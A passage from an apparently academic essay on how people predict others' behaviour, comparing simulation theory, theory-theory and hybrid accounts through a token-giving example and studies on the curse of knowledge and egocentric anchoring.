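- In 1995 they still regarded theory-theory and off-line simulation as the only plausible accounts of how people predict behaviour, and as incompatible with each other. But they accepted that people attribute their own beliefs to others, and found it "quite intriguing" that people might simulate inferences.
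- In 1996, with their colleagues, they called simulation plausible for judgements about grammar and remained "extremely skeptical" about it for behaviour.
- In 1997 they redrew their diagram of simulation so that the inference mechanism could derive further pretend beliefs from the first ones. They also denied ever having held that all mindreading comes from theory.
- In 2000 they proposed the Possible World Box, which gave pretend beliefs a place in the mind, and in 2003 they put the parts together.

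Looking back, Stich says that the early debate overlooked the possibility of a hybrid account, and that he and Nichols later converged with Goldman on one.

In a 1983 book, Stich argued that the everyday way of classifying beliefs by their content has no place in a science of behaviour. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Stich and His Critics*, he also became much less of an eliminativist as he engaged with psychology, and the models he drew with his collaborators refer freely to belief boxes and desire boxes. This is a problem for anyone who uses the mixed model to defend the first step of the eliminativist's argument, because on that model people have beliefs and desires as well as a theory about them.

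### Why they wanted to retire the word "simulation"

By 1997 Stich and Nichols had concluded that neither side could win the debate, because simulation theorists used "simulation" for too many things. In *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* (1997), they separate two of them. In "actual-situation-simulation", the predictor really puts herself in the target's situation. To predict how a room built to distort apparent sizes will look to someone, she can look into it herself. To predict what a colleague will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789, she can do the sum. She could predict a drug's effects on someone by taking it. In the token example, she would ask the experimenter for 100 tokens and see how many she gave away.

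Simulation theorists usually have in mind "pretense-driven-off-line-simulation", which runs on pretend inputs. Actual-situation-simulation doesn't need the special machinery that this process requires. Everyone can agree that people sometimes predict someone else's answer to a sum by doing the sum themselves, but this doesn't support the claim that they run their decision-making on pretend desires.

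Stich complains that simulation theorists counted almost any process that could be called a simulation as a victory for their side. In *Mindreading*, he and Nichols list ten examples, including working out what would happen if war broke out in Saudi Arabia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sees some merit in their proposal to drop the label "simulation", and treats simulation theory as a family of theories.

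Goldman's later definitions were partly an answer to this complaint, but Stich thinks they still don't pick out a natural category. He imagines a diner who glances at his watch as the waiter passes, and a waiter who concludes that the diner wants the check. Perhaps, as Goldman suggests, the waiter unconsciously tries out possible wishes and tests which would lead someone to look at a watch. If the diner does want the check, the waiter's state resembles his and counts as a simulation. If the diner only happened to look at his watch, the waiter's state resembles nothing in the diner's mind, so it doesn't count as one, even though the same thing happened in the waiter's mind in both cases.

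Goldman also allows for attempted simulations, which need only aim to match the target. Stich replies that there is no evidence of such an aim when the process is automatic and unconscious. Without such an aim, the waiter would be simulating only when he was right.

This is a good objection to defining simulation by resemblance. It is weaker against Hurley's definition by reuse, since the waiter reuses the same mechanism in both cases. Reuse is also more useful for the eliminativist's argument, which depends on whether a predictor needs information, not on whether she gets the answer right.

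### Carruthers's verdict

Carruthers calls the chapter on reading other people's minds "an outstanding achievement". He finds that the model explains everyday, developmental, experimental and clinical evidence significantly better than its rivals. The rivals include purely theory-based accounts, the simulation accounts of Gordon and Goldman, and Daniel Dennett's view that people predict others by assuming they are rational.

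The model's better fit with the evidence calls for some caution, because a model with this many parts should fit better than a model with one simply by having more ways to do so. Carruthers had defended a hybrid that relies mainly on information, so he was probably a sympathetic reader. He also compared the model with an earlier version of Goldman's account, which he classed as based only on simulation. Goldman's 2006 hybrid is a closer competitor.

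### What is left of the disagreement with Goldman

The two accounts agree on much of the process, and where they differ they often give the same job to different mechanisms.

| Step | Goldman's account | The mixed model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplying beliefs that the target shares | The predictor's own beliefs | The predictor's own beliefs |
| Finding beliefs that differ | Theory | Information-rich detection |
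| Finding desires | The predictor's own desires by default, adjusted with theory | Information-rich detection |
| Drawing further conclusions | The predictor's own inference mechanism | The predictor's own inference mechanism |
| Reaching a decision | The predictor's own decision-making, run on pretend beliefs and desires | The predictor's own planner, supplied with the target's goals |
| Attributing the result | Introspection, then attribution | Attribution without introspection |

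Both accounts therefore use theory to identify another person's beliefs and desires when there is reason to think they differ from the predictor's. Both also need some assumption that other minds work like one's own. In *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, Robins notes that many simulation theorists accept this assumption as background psychological theory. According to Robins, theory-theorists now describe the remaining dispute as a choice between knowledge-rich and knowledge-poor strategies, while simulation theorists describe it as a disagreement between people who recognize the importance of simulation and people who neglect it.

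Nichols and Stich disagree with Goldman about the role of introspection in predicting other people. For Goldman, the predictor must detect and classify her simulated decision before she can attribute it to the stranger. Nichols and Stich hold that people read their own minds with an entirely separate set of mechanisms from those they use to read others. When we simulate Sven's inference, the conclusion "Maria likes pasta" directly becomes part of a belief about Sven. On their model, someone who lost the ability to introspect could still predict other people, whereas on Goldman's this person should find it very hard.

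Carruthers rejects both Nichols and Stich's and Goldman's views of introspection. He criticizes Nichols and Stich's chapter on self-awareness for relying on a few experiments that nobody had replicated, and argues that much of the separate machinery they propose for self-awareness is unnecessary. For example, to detect what other people see, the mindreading system must already receive the predictor's own perceptions, so it could easily report those too. He thinks people know their own beliefs and desires by interpreting themselves, using evidence such as mental images and inner speech. If he is right, the mixed model is wrong about self-knowledge but could still be right about how people read others, while Goldman's account of both is in doubt.

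The other disagreement, about how the predictor judges the strength of the target's desires, matters more for the tokens. As Stich and Nichols point out, a simulated decision is reliable only if the pretend desires are as strong as the target's. Goldman can say that the predictor gets the strength right by imagining the debt, which makes her want the money about as much as a real debt would. On the mixed model, she has to estimate the strength from what she knows about debtors. If she overestimates how much debt matters to people, she will predict too small a gift, however well her planner works.

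## Can a simulator correct for differences between minds without a theory?

The stranger may differ from the predictor in more ways than debt, and the predictor can't correct for all of them in the same way. For some differences, she only has to pretend to believe or want something different. That isn't enough when her mind would work differently from the stranger's even if they started from the same beliefs and desires. Whether she needs a theory depends partly on the kind of difference.

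### Three ways to differ

An input difference is a difference between what the target and the predictor believe, want or perceive. The stranger who skipped page two of the instructions, and so thinks the other player also has 100 tokens, differs in this way. So does Maxi, who thinks his chocolate is still in the box. To correct for an input difference, the predictor changes her pretend inputs but does not change how she makes decisions.

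A parameter difference is a difference in degree within a mechanism that both people share. The target may, for instance, have a weaker memory or be more cautious. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation gives the example of predicting how someone will solve a problem by solving it oneself and then allowing for a difference in skill. This can be hard. A strong chess player predicting a beginner's move has to find the kind of bad move that beginners make, not just the best move.

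An architectural difference is a difference in the kind of mechanism that produces the behaviour. People with severe face blindness can see a face clearly without being able to tell whose it is. A man with this condition may walk past his own sister at a station and recognize her only when she speaks. A predictor who imagines seeing her own sister will imagine stopping to say hello, and pretending to be more or less cautious or forgetful won't change that. She could predict that he will walk past by imagining that a stranger is approaching, but she would think to do this only if she knew that he can't recognize faces. To predict that he will recognize his sister when she speaks, she would also need to know that he can still recognize voices.

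It is often unclear which kind of difference explains what someone does. If the stranger gives 15 tokens where the predictor would give 25, the stranger may want the money more, or may be more cautious about giving anything away. Or the stranger may give away a fixed share of every windfall out of habit, without weighing anything up. All three explanations fit today's gift, but they lead to different predictions about later behavior. A stranger who is short of money will give more once the debt is paid off, a cautious one will also turn down risky bets, and one with a fixed habit will keep giving the same share whatever happens. A predictor can therefore get today's gift right for the wrong reason and then be wrong about what the stranger does later.

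### What a correction has to contain

Treating a mind as a simple function helps illustrate the problem, though nobody thinks a mind is one. Let *i* stand for the target's actual beliefs, desires and perceptions, and *M* for the mechanism that turns them into a decision, *M(i)*. The predictor chooses pretend inputs, *j*, and runs them through her own mechanism, *S*, which gives *S(j)*. If she then adjusts the result using a correction, *g*, her prediction is *g(S(j))*.

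Davies quotes Goldman's two conditions for simulating without a theory. The predictor's mechanism *S* must be relevantly similar to the target's mechanism *M*, and her input *j* must be relevantly similar to the target's input *i*. If both match exactly, *S(j)* equals *M(i)* and *g* is not needed. If *j* is wrong, the predictor should change *j*. If *S* differs from *M*, she has to either use *g* or try to make *S* work more like *M* temporarily.

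Suppose the predictor always gives away a quarter of her tokens. The stranger is more cautious and sets aside 40 tokens before giving away a quarter of the rest. With 100 tokens, the predictor would give 25 and the stranger gives 15, so *g* has to turn 25 into 15. The predictor could subtract 10 or multiply by 0.6. Both corrections fit the one gift she has seen, but they give different predictions for other numbers of tokens.

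| Tokens to share | Predictor would give | Stranger gives | Subtracting 10 | Multiplying by 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 200 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 30 |

Subtracting 10 works for all three amounts because the stranger holds back a fixed reserve of 40 and gives a quarter of the rest, and a quarter of 40 is 10. If the stranger instead gave a smaller fraction of the total, the predictor would have to multiply rather than subtract. Subtracting 10 also fails if there are only 20 tokens, because the stranger would give nothing and the corrected prediction would be minus 5. Unless she is lucky, a predictor needs information about how the two mechanisms differ to find a correction that works across many situations.

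A simulator cannot correct some differences by adjusting only the result. Suppose the predictor gives 25 whether or not the other player will learn her name, while another stranger gives 25 when named and 5 when anonymous. Her simulation produces 25 in both cases, and no rule based only on that number can yield 25 in one case and 5 in the other. The adjustment would also have to depend on whether the gift is anonymous and how much that matters to this stranger. Most of the prediction would then come from the adjustment, not the simulation. The predictor could instead change her inputs and pretend to care a lot about her reputation, but then she has to know that the stranger cares about it.

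But she needs to know only about the difference, not everything about how the stranger decides. In the reserve example, she doesn't have to know how greed and conscience lead people to give away about a quarter of their money, because her own mind supplies that figure. The main attraction of a hybrid account is that it requires less knowledge of how other people decide.

The places where a predictor can correct a simulation are also places where she can spoil it. Heal pointed out several ways in which a predictor's own beliefs can affect what she predicts by simulation, and Stich and Nichols sort them into upstream, midstream and downstream effects, which correspond roughly to *j*, *S* and *g*:

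- Upstream, the predictor may mistakenly believe that all devout Catholics expect to go to hell if they work in a hospital that performs abortions. When a devout Catholic gets a job offer from such a hospital, she will start her simulation from the wrong beliefs.
- Midstream, she may be furious because she thinks that someone has deliberately erased her computer files. Her anger can then affect the decisions she imagines making as well as her real ones.
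- Downstream, her simulation may correctly show that someone will turn down a job, but she may overrule it because a friend of that person expects them to accept.

### The suspension bridge

Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is really a kind of theorizing. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can only use her knowledge of bridges to work out how she would behave. Dennett thought that pretending to have another person's beliefs likewise requires knowledge, which must be "something like a theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example in which someone believes that no bridge can hold more than its own weight. Asked about a three-ton elephant on a two-ton bridge, this person will imagine the bridge collapsing. The imagined collapse comes entirely from the principle, so more imagining won't correct the error if the principle is false.

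Heal and Goldman replied that simulating a person is different from simulating a bridge. Nothing inside me works like a bridge, so I need a theory to guide me when I pretend to be one. But I do have a mind, and if yours is relevantly similar, I can find out what follows from your beliefs and desires by running a similar process in myself, without knowing how the process works. In the notation above, *S* is close enough to *M* that the predictor doesn't need *g*.

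This is a good reply to the claim that simulation is always theory, but Heal and Goldman concede a lot by accepting that Dennett is right about radically different systems. Bridges and identical twins are the two ends of a long range of similarity, and not all people are near the twin end. The man with face blindness is very like the predictor when he adds up a bill but very unlike her when he looks for his sister in a crowd. Whether two minds are relevantly similar therefore depends on what one is trying to predict about the other. This is much harder to judge when the target is, for example, a language model, which learned from human writing but has no human brain.

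The reply also doesn't help with choosing the inputs. A predictor whose mind works exactly like the stranger's will still get the gift wrong if she doesn't know about the debt.

Dennett's bridge example therefore supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted, but it also shows that simulation theorists sometimes claim too much. A predictor can do without theory if the target is just like her, but has to rely on it entirely if the target is as unlike her as a bridge. Between these extremes, the less the target resembles her, the more she has to know to predict it.

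### Does a simulator have to assume that others are like her?

In 1999 the philosopher Frank Jackson tried to revive Dennett's argument. He argued that if simulation works only because people are alike, a simulator has to assume that the target is like her. She presumably gets this assumption from a general principle, for example, that human beings are psychologically similar, so she relies on a theory.

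One answer, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a predictor can rely on being like a stranger without believing that they are alike. Similarly, salt dissolves in water because of its molecular structure, and the process requires no knowledge of chemistry. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, makes a similar point about people who predict that strangers will share their tastes. Gordon thinks these people leave unchanged the preferences that guide their own decisions, without assuming that others are like them, although psychologists often describe them as making that assumption.

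Jackson's principle that "human beings are psychologically similar" would also be of little use to an eliminativist. It does not mention beliefs or desires, and someone who thought neither exists could still agree that human brains work in much the same way.

The comparison with salt works less well once the predictor starts making corrections. Salt doesn't dissolve in cooking oil, and it can't adjust to being in oil rather than water. A predictor can benefit from similarities she has never noticed, but she can't correct for the way a toddler or a face-blind man differs from her other targets unless something in her registers the difference. Jackson's objection therefore fails against simple projection, which doesn't require her to assume that people are alike, but a version of it survives against corrected simulation, which requires some information about how they differ.

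### Heal's limit

Heal draws the boundary differently. In a passage that Stich and Nichols quote, she says that simulation theorists should confidently claim only cases that meet three conditions: the process starts from something with content, meaning that it is about something; it ends in something with content; and the two contents are "rationally or intelligibly linked". Her sushi order meets all three conditions, but a drug fails the first because it isn't about anything.

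There is good reason to think that rational links need no theory of minds. To work out what someone who wants sushi will do, the predictor thinks about restaurants and telephones, as she would if she were hungry. Davies makes this more precise by distinguishing two things she might do in imagination. She might entertain the hypothesis "I believe that the restaurant delivers", which is about a mental state, and infer another mental state from it. Or she might imagine believing that the restaurant delivers, in which case her pretend belief is only about the restaurant. A mechanism that takes her from thoughts about restaurants to thoughts about telephones doesn't contain a psychological theory, even a tacit one, because nothing in it is about psychology.

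If Heal is right, we can tell in advance which corrections need a theory. The predictor can correct for the unread page by imagining that the other player has 100 tokens and reasoning from there. But to correct for a sleepless night, she needs to know how tiredness affects generosity.

Heal also uses the restriction to explain why people sometimes make bad predictions. In several experiments, researchers gave people a mug with their school's logo on it and then offered to buy it back. The owners usually asked for much more money than people who were choosing between the mug and cash. George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler (1995) asked people to imagine owning such a mug and to state the lowest price they would accept for it. Once the same people had the mug, they wanted more for it than they had predicted. Heal argues that owning a mug doesn't make it a better mug, so the owners' stronger attachment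 isn't rational and nobody should expect a simulation to reveal it.

Stich and Nichols object that Heal's idea of rationality stretches to fit whatever people manage to predict. She says she doesn't mean rationality in the strict sense of logic and statistics, because people reason under pressure and properly take short cuts. But then it is hard to say what she excludes. In an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive half an hour after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes before they arrived. Of the people who read this, 96% said that Mr Tees would be more upset, and they were probably right. Yet both men missed their flights, and neither could have done anything about it. If it is intelligible for Mr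 Tees to be more upset, it is hard to see why it isn't also intelligible to grow attached to a mug.

Mistakes in reasoning raise the same difficulty. When told that Linda is a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Stich and Nichols found in an informal test that people are good at predicting this mistake. But people don't predict that someone who learns that the evidence for a belief was fake will often go on believing it. Heal calls this second mistake a striking case of irrationality. Stich and Nichols suspect that the only relevant difference between the two mistakes is that people can predict the first.

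They suggest keeping part of Heal's idea. Pretend beliefs and desires can probably drive some of the mechanisms that real ones drive, but not all, and only research on each mechanism will show which. This view is more modest than Heal's and probably closer to the truth. But Heal's restriction was useful here because it let us tell in advance which corrections need a theory, and we would lose that.

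Parameter differences are awkward for Heal in any case. Caution affects how people get from their thoughts to a decision, but it isn't itself a thought. Perhaps the predictor can deal with it by pretending to think that a reserve of 40 tokens is prudent, which would turn a parameter difference into an input difference. This seems reasonable for caution, because people can be cautious for reasons. It doesn't work for a weak memory, because forgetting a friend's birthday isn't something people do for reasons. To predict what someone will have forgotten, the predictor needs to know what sort of thing people forget.

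### Becoming the other person

Gordon has gone furthest in trying to do without a theory. He distinguishes imagining oneself in someone's situation from imagining being that person in that situation. To predict how upset Mr Tees will be, the predictor could imagine that she herself has just missed a flight by five minutes, or she could play Mr Tees, as an actor would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gordon describes playing Mr Tees as a shift in which "I" comes to refer, within the imagination, to Mr Tees.

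Once she has made this shift, she doesn't have to examine her own mental states and then transfer them to him. If she wants to know whether Mr Tees believes there is another flight tonight, she asks, still in character, whether there is another flight tonight. If her answer is yes, he believes there is. Someone playing the stranger with the tokens can likewise ask how many the other player has, and answer "100". Gordon thinks that in most cases the predictor doesn't need the concept of belief, because playing the part is a way of representing the other person's state of mind.

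On this view the predictor changes *S* until it works like *M*, instead of running her usual *S* and applying *g* to the result. This could handle the anonymous giver, whose choice can't be predicted by an adjustment based only on the number 25, because someone who plays that part well will decide differently when nobody will learn her name. But the predictor still has to change herself in the right direction. An actor can play a miser badly, and we find that out by comparing the performance with the miser's actual behaviour.

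A case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show what the transformation involves. Someone is predicting how an acquaintance will vote, and she thinks candidate A is obviously better. She then remembers things the acquaintance has said and peculiarities in how they dress, eat and entertain themselves. She tries to get behind this behaviour as an actor gets behind a script, and the acquaintance she now imagines in the voting booth might choose candidate B.

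The predictor has to choose which of the acquaintance's peculiarities to use. She may also remember that the acquaintance is left-handed and had a cold in March, but she won't build a character out of those, so she seems to know which characteristics go with which votes. Gordon could answer that she doesn't have to know this, because she takes on as much of the person as she can and her own mind works out what is relevant. That is plausible for what the acquaintance has said. If she pretends to think that taxes are too high, she will find herself leaning towards the candidate who promises to cut them. It is much less plausible for clothes and food. If vegetarians tend to vote for B, pretending to dislike meat won't necessarily make B seem any better, and she will predict more accurately if she knows how vegetarians vote.

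### Projection, then correction

In his later chapter, Gordon explains how a person gets into character. She begins by projecting her own view of things onto the other person, and corrects this projection when it leads to wrong predictions. If all goes well, she ends up projected into the other person's point of view. Gordon compares the process to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly always very similar, so an efficient system treats each frame as a prediction of the next and stores only the changes. A mind that treats other people as copies of itself and stores only the exceptions would similarly save a great deal of effort.

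This correction depends on inverse planning. When people plan, they start from goals and facts and work out what to do. To understand someone else's action, they try out different goals and facts until they find some that would have led to it. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, whose work Gordon draws on, describe this as reversing a theory of how people plan, but they accept that a simulation account would fit their data equally well. Gordon asks why a brain that already has a planning system would also need a theory of one.

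He then considers what should happen to the predictor's own beliefs and desires when she turns from planning her own actions to understanding someone else's:

- She could suspend them all and start from nothing.
- She could keep them all and add nothing.
- She could keep them to begin with, and suspend, change or add to them as needed.

Gordon rejects the first two and accepts the third. Suppose a man is walking towards a puddle. Someone who suspended everything would throw away two useful pieces of information, that there is a puddle and that wet feet are unpleasant. Someone who kept everything would expect him to step around it, and couldn't explain why he walked straight in. Someone who modifies as needed can notice that he is looking at his phone and leave the puddle out of her simulation, so that the simulated man carries on as if the pavement were dry. She doesn't have to think about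 his beliefs, because she has only taken one fact out of the world as she imagines it for him.

A predictor may get a good generalization about people from simulation, so finding that she has it doesn't show that she relies on a theory. A theory-theorist might say that the predictor expected him to avoid the puddle because she knows that people avoid puddles. Gordon doubts that anyone learns this by watching people near puddles. More likely, we believe it because we don't like stepping in them ourselves. Few of us have a rule for whether a sprinter in a hundred-metre race would run around a puddle or through it. We imagine wanting to win and wanting to stay dry, and our answer depends on whether the race is only a practice run.

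Many corrections are fairly simple on this account. A bear coming towards me looks less threatening to someone far away, and I can correct for this by imagining the view from there. Gordon treats social roles in the same way: a diner can take up a waiter's point of view much as she would take up the view from another seat. He also thinks that there are some states we don't project onto others at all. If my tooth hurts, I don't expect yours to, and he suggests that infants acquire "export prohibitions" against projecting pain as they learn to tell themselves apart from others.

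### Can trial and error find the right correction?

Suppose the predictor projects herself onto the stranger and expects a gift of 25, but the stranger gives 15. She now knows that she needs to change something, but she can't work out what from the error alone. The stranger could be in debt, cautious, annoyed with the experimenter, or convinced that the other player is already rich. Any of these could produce a gift of 15. Goldman faced a similar problem in accounting for how people explain one another's actions, and he granted that theory guides them to the likelier hypotheses. Gordon needs another answer if he wants to avoid theory.

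She might lower her next prediction to 15 without asking why. If the stranger plays again with 100 tokens, she will be right, using only the memory of her mistake. A machine that contained no information about minds could do the same. So trial and error can find a correction without general information if the same person keeps facing the same choice and the predictor sees the result each time, as often happens with family and colleagues.

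Correcting the prediction is harder when the situation changes. After one gift of 15, the predictor doesn't know whether to subtract 10 or multiply by 0.6. If the stranger now has 200 tokens, subtracting gives a prediction of 40 and multiplying gives 30. Another gift would rule out one of these corrections, but countless others would fit both gifts. Anyone who learns from experience has this problem and has to prefer some corrections to others that fit equally well.

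The preference needn't come from a theory of minds, since people may just try the smallest change first, as the comparison with video might suggest. But while engineers can measure how much one frame differs from the next, it is unclear whether supposing that the stranger is in debt is a smaller change than supposing that the stranger missed a page. Someone who finds one of these more natural has probably learned something about which is more common.

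In practice the predictor often has a clue about what the target doesn't know. She saw the stranger put the instructions down after page one, so she leaves what page two says out of her simulation. Gordon could describe this as a routine in which the mind drops whatever the target wasn't there to see. Such a routine wouldn't have to contain a sentence about seeing and knowing, and a child could follow it without being able to explain it. But it would apply to everybody, so it would do the same job as a generalization about people. It could also fail in the same way, by giving the wrong result if someone had told the stranger about page two.

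The most serious problem for Gordon is that people often make predictions about strangers, with no earlier mistakes to learn from. Gordon accepts that adults can adjust in advance for someone's personal history, social role, relationships and culture. He suggests that people keep templates, ready-made sets of changes to themselves, as an actress might slip straight into the role of Lady Macbeth. Some templates fit particular people and others whole classes of people. He adds that irrational biases as well as evidence may shape them.

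A template for one's sister could come entirely from years of being wrong about her, but a template for people in debt has to help with debtors one has never met. It is general, it concerns how certain people think and choose, and evidence can count for or against it. Theory-theorists might prefer to write it out as a set of principles, but they have little reason to deny that it is a theory, since most of them never required a theory to consist of sentences. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually make these adjustments, but Gordon's account shows that corrections can do without general information about minds only when both the person and the situation are familiar.

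### When does knowing about people amount to having a theory?

If "theory" covers any information about people, nobody can correct for a difference without one. Davies recommends a broad definition like this, as do Stich and Nichols. On that definition, remembering that the stranger gave 15 tokens last week counts as having a very small theory. This makes the question easy to answer, but the answer doesn't help an eliminativist, because it would still be true that the stranger gave 15 tokens even if beliefs and desires turned out not to exist.

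Goldman uses a narrower definition. In a passage that Davies quotes, he says the claim that matters to theory-theory is that people use information about causal generalizations. The memory of one gift is not a generalization. The predictor must expect the stranger to go on behaving in the same way, but she also expects this of objects such as her kettle, so the expectation needn't be special knowledge about minds. Goldman had already accepted in 1989 that people often rely only on what they have learned from past cases.

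Some generalizations also seem too superficial to count as theory. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone who predicts her own reaction by thinking "I always become fatalistic in such situations". This describes how she behaves and not how her mind produces the behaviour, so according to the entry it isn't theoretical in the sense that theory-theory needs. By the same standard, "this stranger gives less just before payday" isn't theoretical, but "people in debt give less because they want money more than they want to seem generous" is, since it explains their behaviour by their desires.

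Learned associations are harder to classify. The predictor may have learned to expect smaller gifts from people in shabby coats without being able to say why. On Davies's own account of tacit knowledge, which Heal (1994) regarded as the best available, a mechanism contains tacit knowledge of a rule if it contributes to her predictions as the rule would contribute to a chain of reasoning. So if one association lowers her predictions about gifts, tips and bets, it works like a single premise about poorer people, but three separate habits would not amount to such a premise.

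It also matters where in the simulation the association acts. If it lowers the final number, it links coats to gifts and doesn't involve anyone's desires. If it makes her pretend to want money more before she decides, it links coats to desires, and she could be wrong about what people in shabby coats want even when she predicts the gift correctly. So correcting the inputs brings in folk psychology in a way that correcting the output may not. Gordon would describe the inputs differently, since he thinks she only has to imagine a world in which money looks more attractive. But she would still have to know for whom it looks more attractive, and by how much.

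A template can be wrong even though it is a model and not a set of statements. An engineer who files down the wings of a model aircraft states no law of aerodynamics, but she can file them to the wrong shape. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gordon holds that I may represent another person as a stored set of modifications of myself, and that the details of these modifications need empirical support. This weakens one of simulation theorists' best defenses, Heal's point about working specimens. A predictor who uses her own mind unchanged has a model that is bound to fit anyone who is like her. When she changes it to match someone who isn't, the changed parts work as she supposes that person's mind works, and she may be wrong.

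## How do people correct for differences between themselves and other people?

Psychologists have run many experiments on how adults adjust for differences between themselves and others, and have usually found that they adjust too little. In the token example, a predictor who would give 25 tokens and knows that the stranger is in debt might predict that the stranger will give 20, when the stranger actually gives 15.

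There are at least three ways to explain this kind of error, so it is weaker evidence for simulation than it looks. The predictor may be simulating the stranger but correcting too little for her own financial comfort. She may instead be applying a theory about debtors and using her own answer wherever the theory has a gap. Or she may be doing neither, and just find the number 25 hard to set aside once she has thought of it.

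### Knowing where the violin is

People who know a fact find it harder to predict what someone who doesn't know it will do, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In 2007 Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults for it with a harder version of the Maxi story. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four containers, so that a red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each container.

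Birch and Bloom told three groups of about 50 people that Denise had moved the violin from the blue container, where Vicki had left it. They told one group that it was now in the red container and another that it was in the purple one, but didn't tell the third where it was. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports that people who knew the violin was in the red container put the chance of Vicki looking there at 34%, compared with 23% for people who didn't know where it was. They also thought she was less likely to look in the blue container (59% against 71%). Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults only when it points to something the other person might plausibly do, such as looking in the old spot.

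The effect is probably much smaller than this suggests. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran the experiment seven more times, with about 2,900 people in the three conditions. The difference between two groups' average ratings was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual ratings vary) in the original study and 0.20 in the seven new experiments combined. The original study would have had less than a one in three chance of detecting an effect that small.

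It also isn't clear that the remaining effect comes from knowledge. In one of the new experiments, another group read that Denise had rearranged the containers, but not that she had moved the violin. This group still put the chance of Vicki looking in the red container at 29%, not significantly different from the 33% given by people who knew the violin was there. Across all seven experiments, knowing the violin was in the red container did not significantly lower people's ratings of the blue one. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that people may partly be struggling to hold two views of the situation in mind at once.

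Even the original result would not have shown how people predict Vicki's search, because simulation and theory could both explain it. A simulator who failed to set aside her own knowledge might imagine Vicki going to the red container, but reject the purple one because it seemed an odd place to look. Someone using a theory might know that people search where they last saw things, but be unsure whether that means the blue container or its old location, and use her own knowledge to decide. Samuel (2020) also asks whether an egocentric bias requires another person's perspective. If people made the same mistake about where the violin appears in an old photograph of the room, the mistake would not be specific to reasoning about minds.

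The curse seems to be stronger in young children. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt put comparable effects in three- and four-year-olds at 0.55 to 0.59. According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, young children are just as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task when they don't have to overcome the curse. So a three-year-old who says that Maxi will look in the cupboard may understand false beliefs but be unable to set aside what she knows about the chocolate. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, call for new tests that could identify the mechanism behind such mistakes.

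### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that adults correct for differences by starting from their own view and moving away from it in small jumps. After each jump they check whether the new estimate is plausible for the other person, and they stop at the first one that is. Suppose the predictor would give 25 herself, and thinks that a stranger in debt might plausibly give anything from 10 to 20. She will stop at 20 as she comes down from 25, even though the middle of her range is 15.

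Several of their experiments used ambiguous messages. For example, Tom goes to see a comedian on a friend's recommendation, hates the show, and leaves another friend a message saying that you have to see this man to believe how hilarious he is. Participants know what Tom thought of the show, but the friend who gets the message doesn't. In one experiment, 96 students at the University of Chicago judged whether the listener would take each of twelve such messages as sarcastic. Half the messages followed a bad experience, like Tom's, and half followed a good one.

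Students who had three seconds to answer expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages that followed a bad experience and 28% of those that followed a good one. For students who took their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. The hurried students also took longer to answer when they thought the listener would disagree with them (1,013 milliseconds against 820). These results fit the idea that correction takes time. They also suggest that people with enough time can correct almost completely, at least when they only have to allow for a fact the other person doesn't know.

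People also correct more for what others don't know when they can win a reward for accuracy. Outside a dining hall in Vancouver, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and about four in five thought they could taste the difference. In an earlier test, people who hadn't been told which was which identified the drinks correctly only half the time. The students estimated how many of these uninformed tasters would get it right. Those offered no reward said 65% on average, while those who could win a $50 voucher for the best estimate said 54%.

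The most informative experiment tested where people stop correcting for these differences. Some of the 78 Harvard students in it estimated the percentage of readers who would think an email from Tom was sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible.

| What the students knew | Average estimate | Average plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom was being sarcastic | 61% | 59% to 73% |
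| Tom was being sincere | 78% | 64% to 78% |

In both cases the estimate fell at the end of the range nearest to the student's own reading of the email. If people averaged their own view with what they knew about others, their estimates should have been closer to the middle. But when students had only three seconds, those who knew that Tom was being sarcastic estimated 44%, far below the range that other hurried students found plausible. Epley and colleagues reply that people use a different process to come up with a range. That may be right, but then the ranges are less reliable evidence of where the other students stopped.

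More recent research on anchoring in general has found evidence against this kind of model. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, published at the end of 2025, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people stay closer to a starting number when they have less time to move away from it. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. However, their starting numbers were more or less random, and Epley and colleagues had already argued that people adjust from their own views but not from numbers that an experimenter supplies. So the model may still hold for predicting other people, but research on other kinds of anchoring no longer gives it much support.

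Epley's experiments can be explained without simulation. The students already knew how the message sounded to them, and could start from there without giving their minds pretend inputs. They did need some idea of what an uninformed listener might plausibly think, or they wouldn't have known when to stop adjusting. They could have got this idea through simulation, by imagining hearing the message without the background. They could also have relied on a general belief about how easily people detect sarcasm, in which case the model combines a self-centred starting point with a theory.

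### Slow answers

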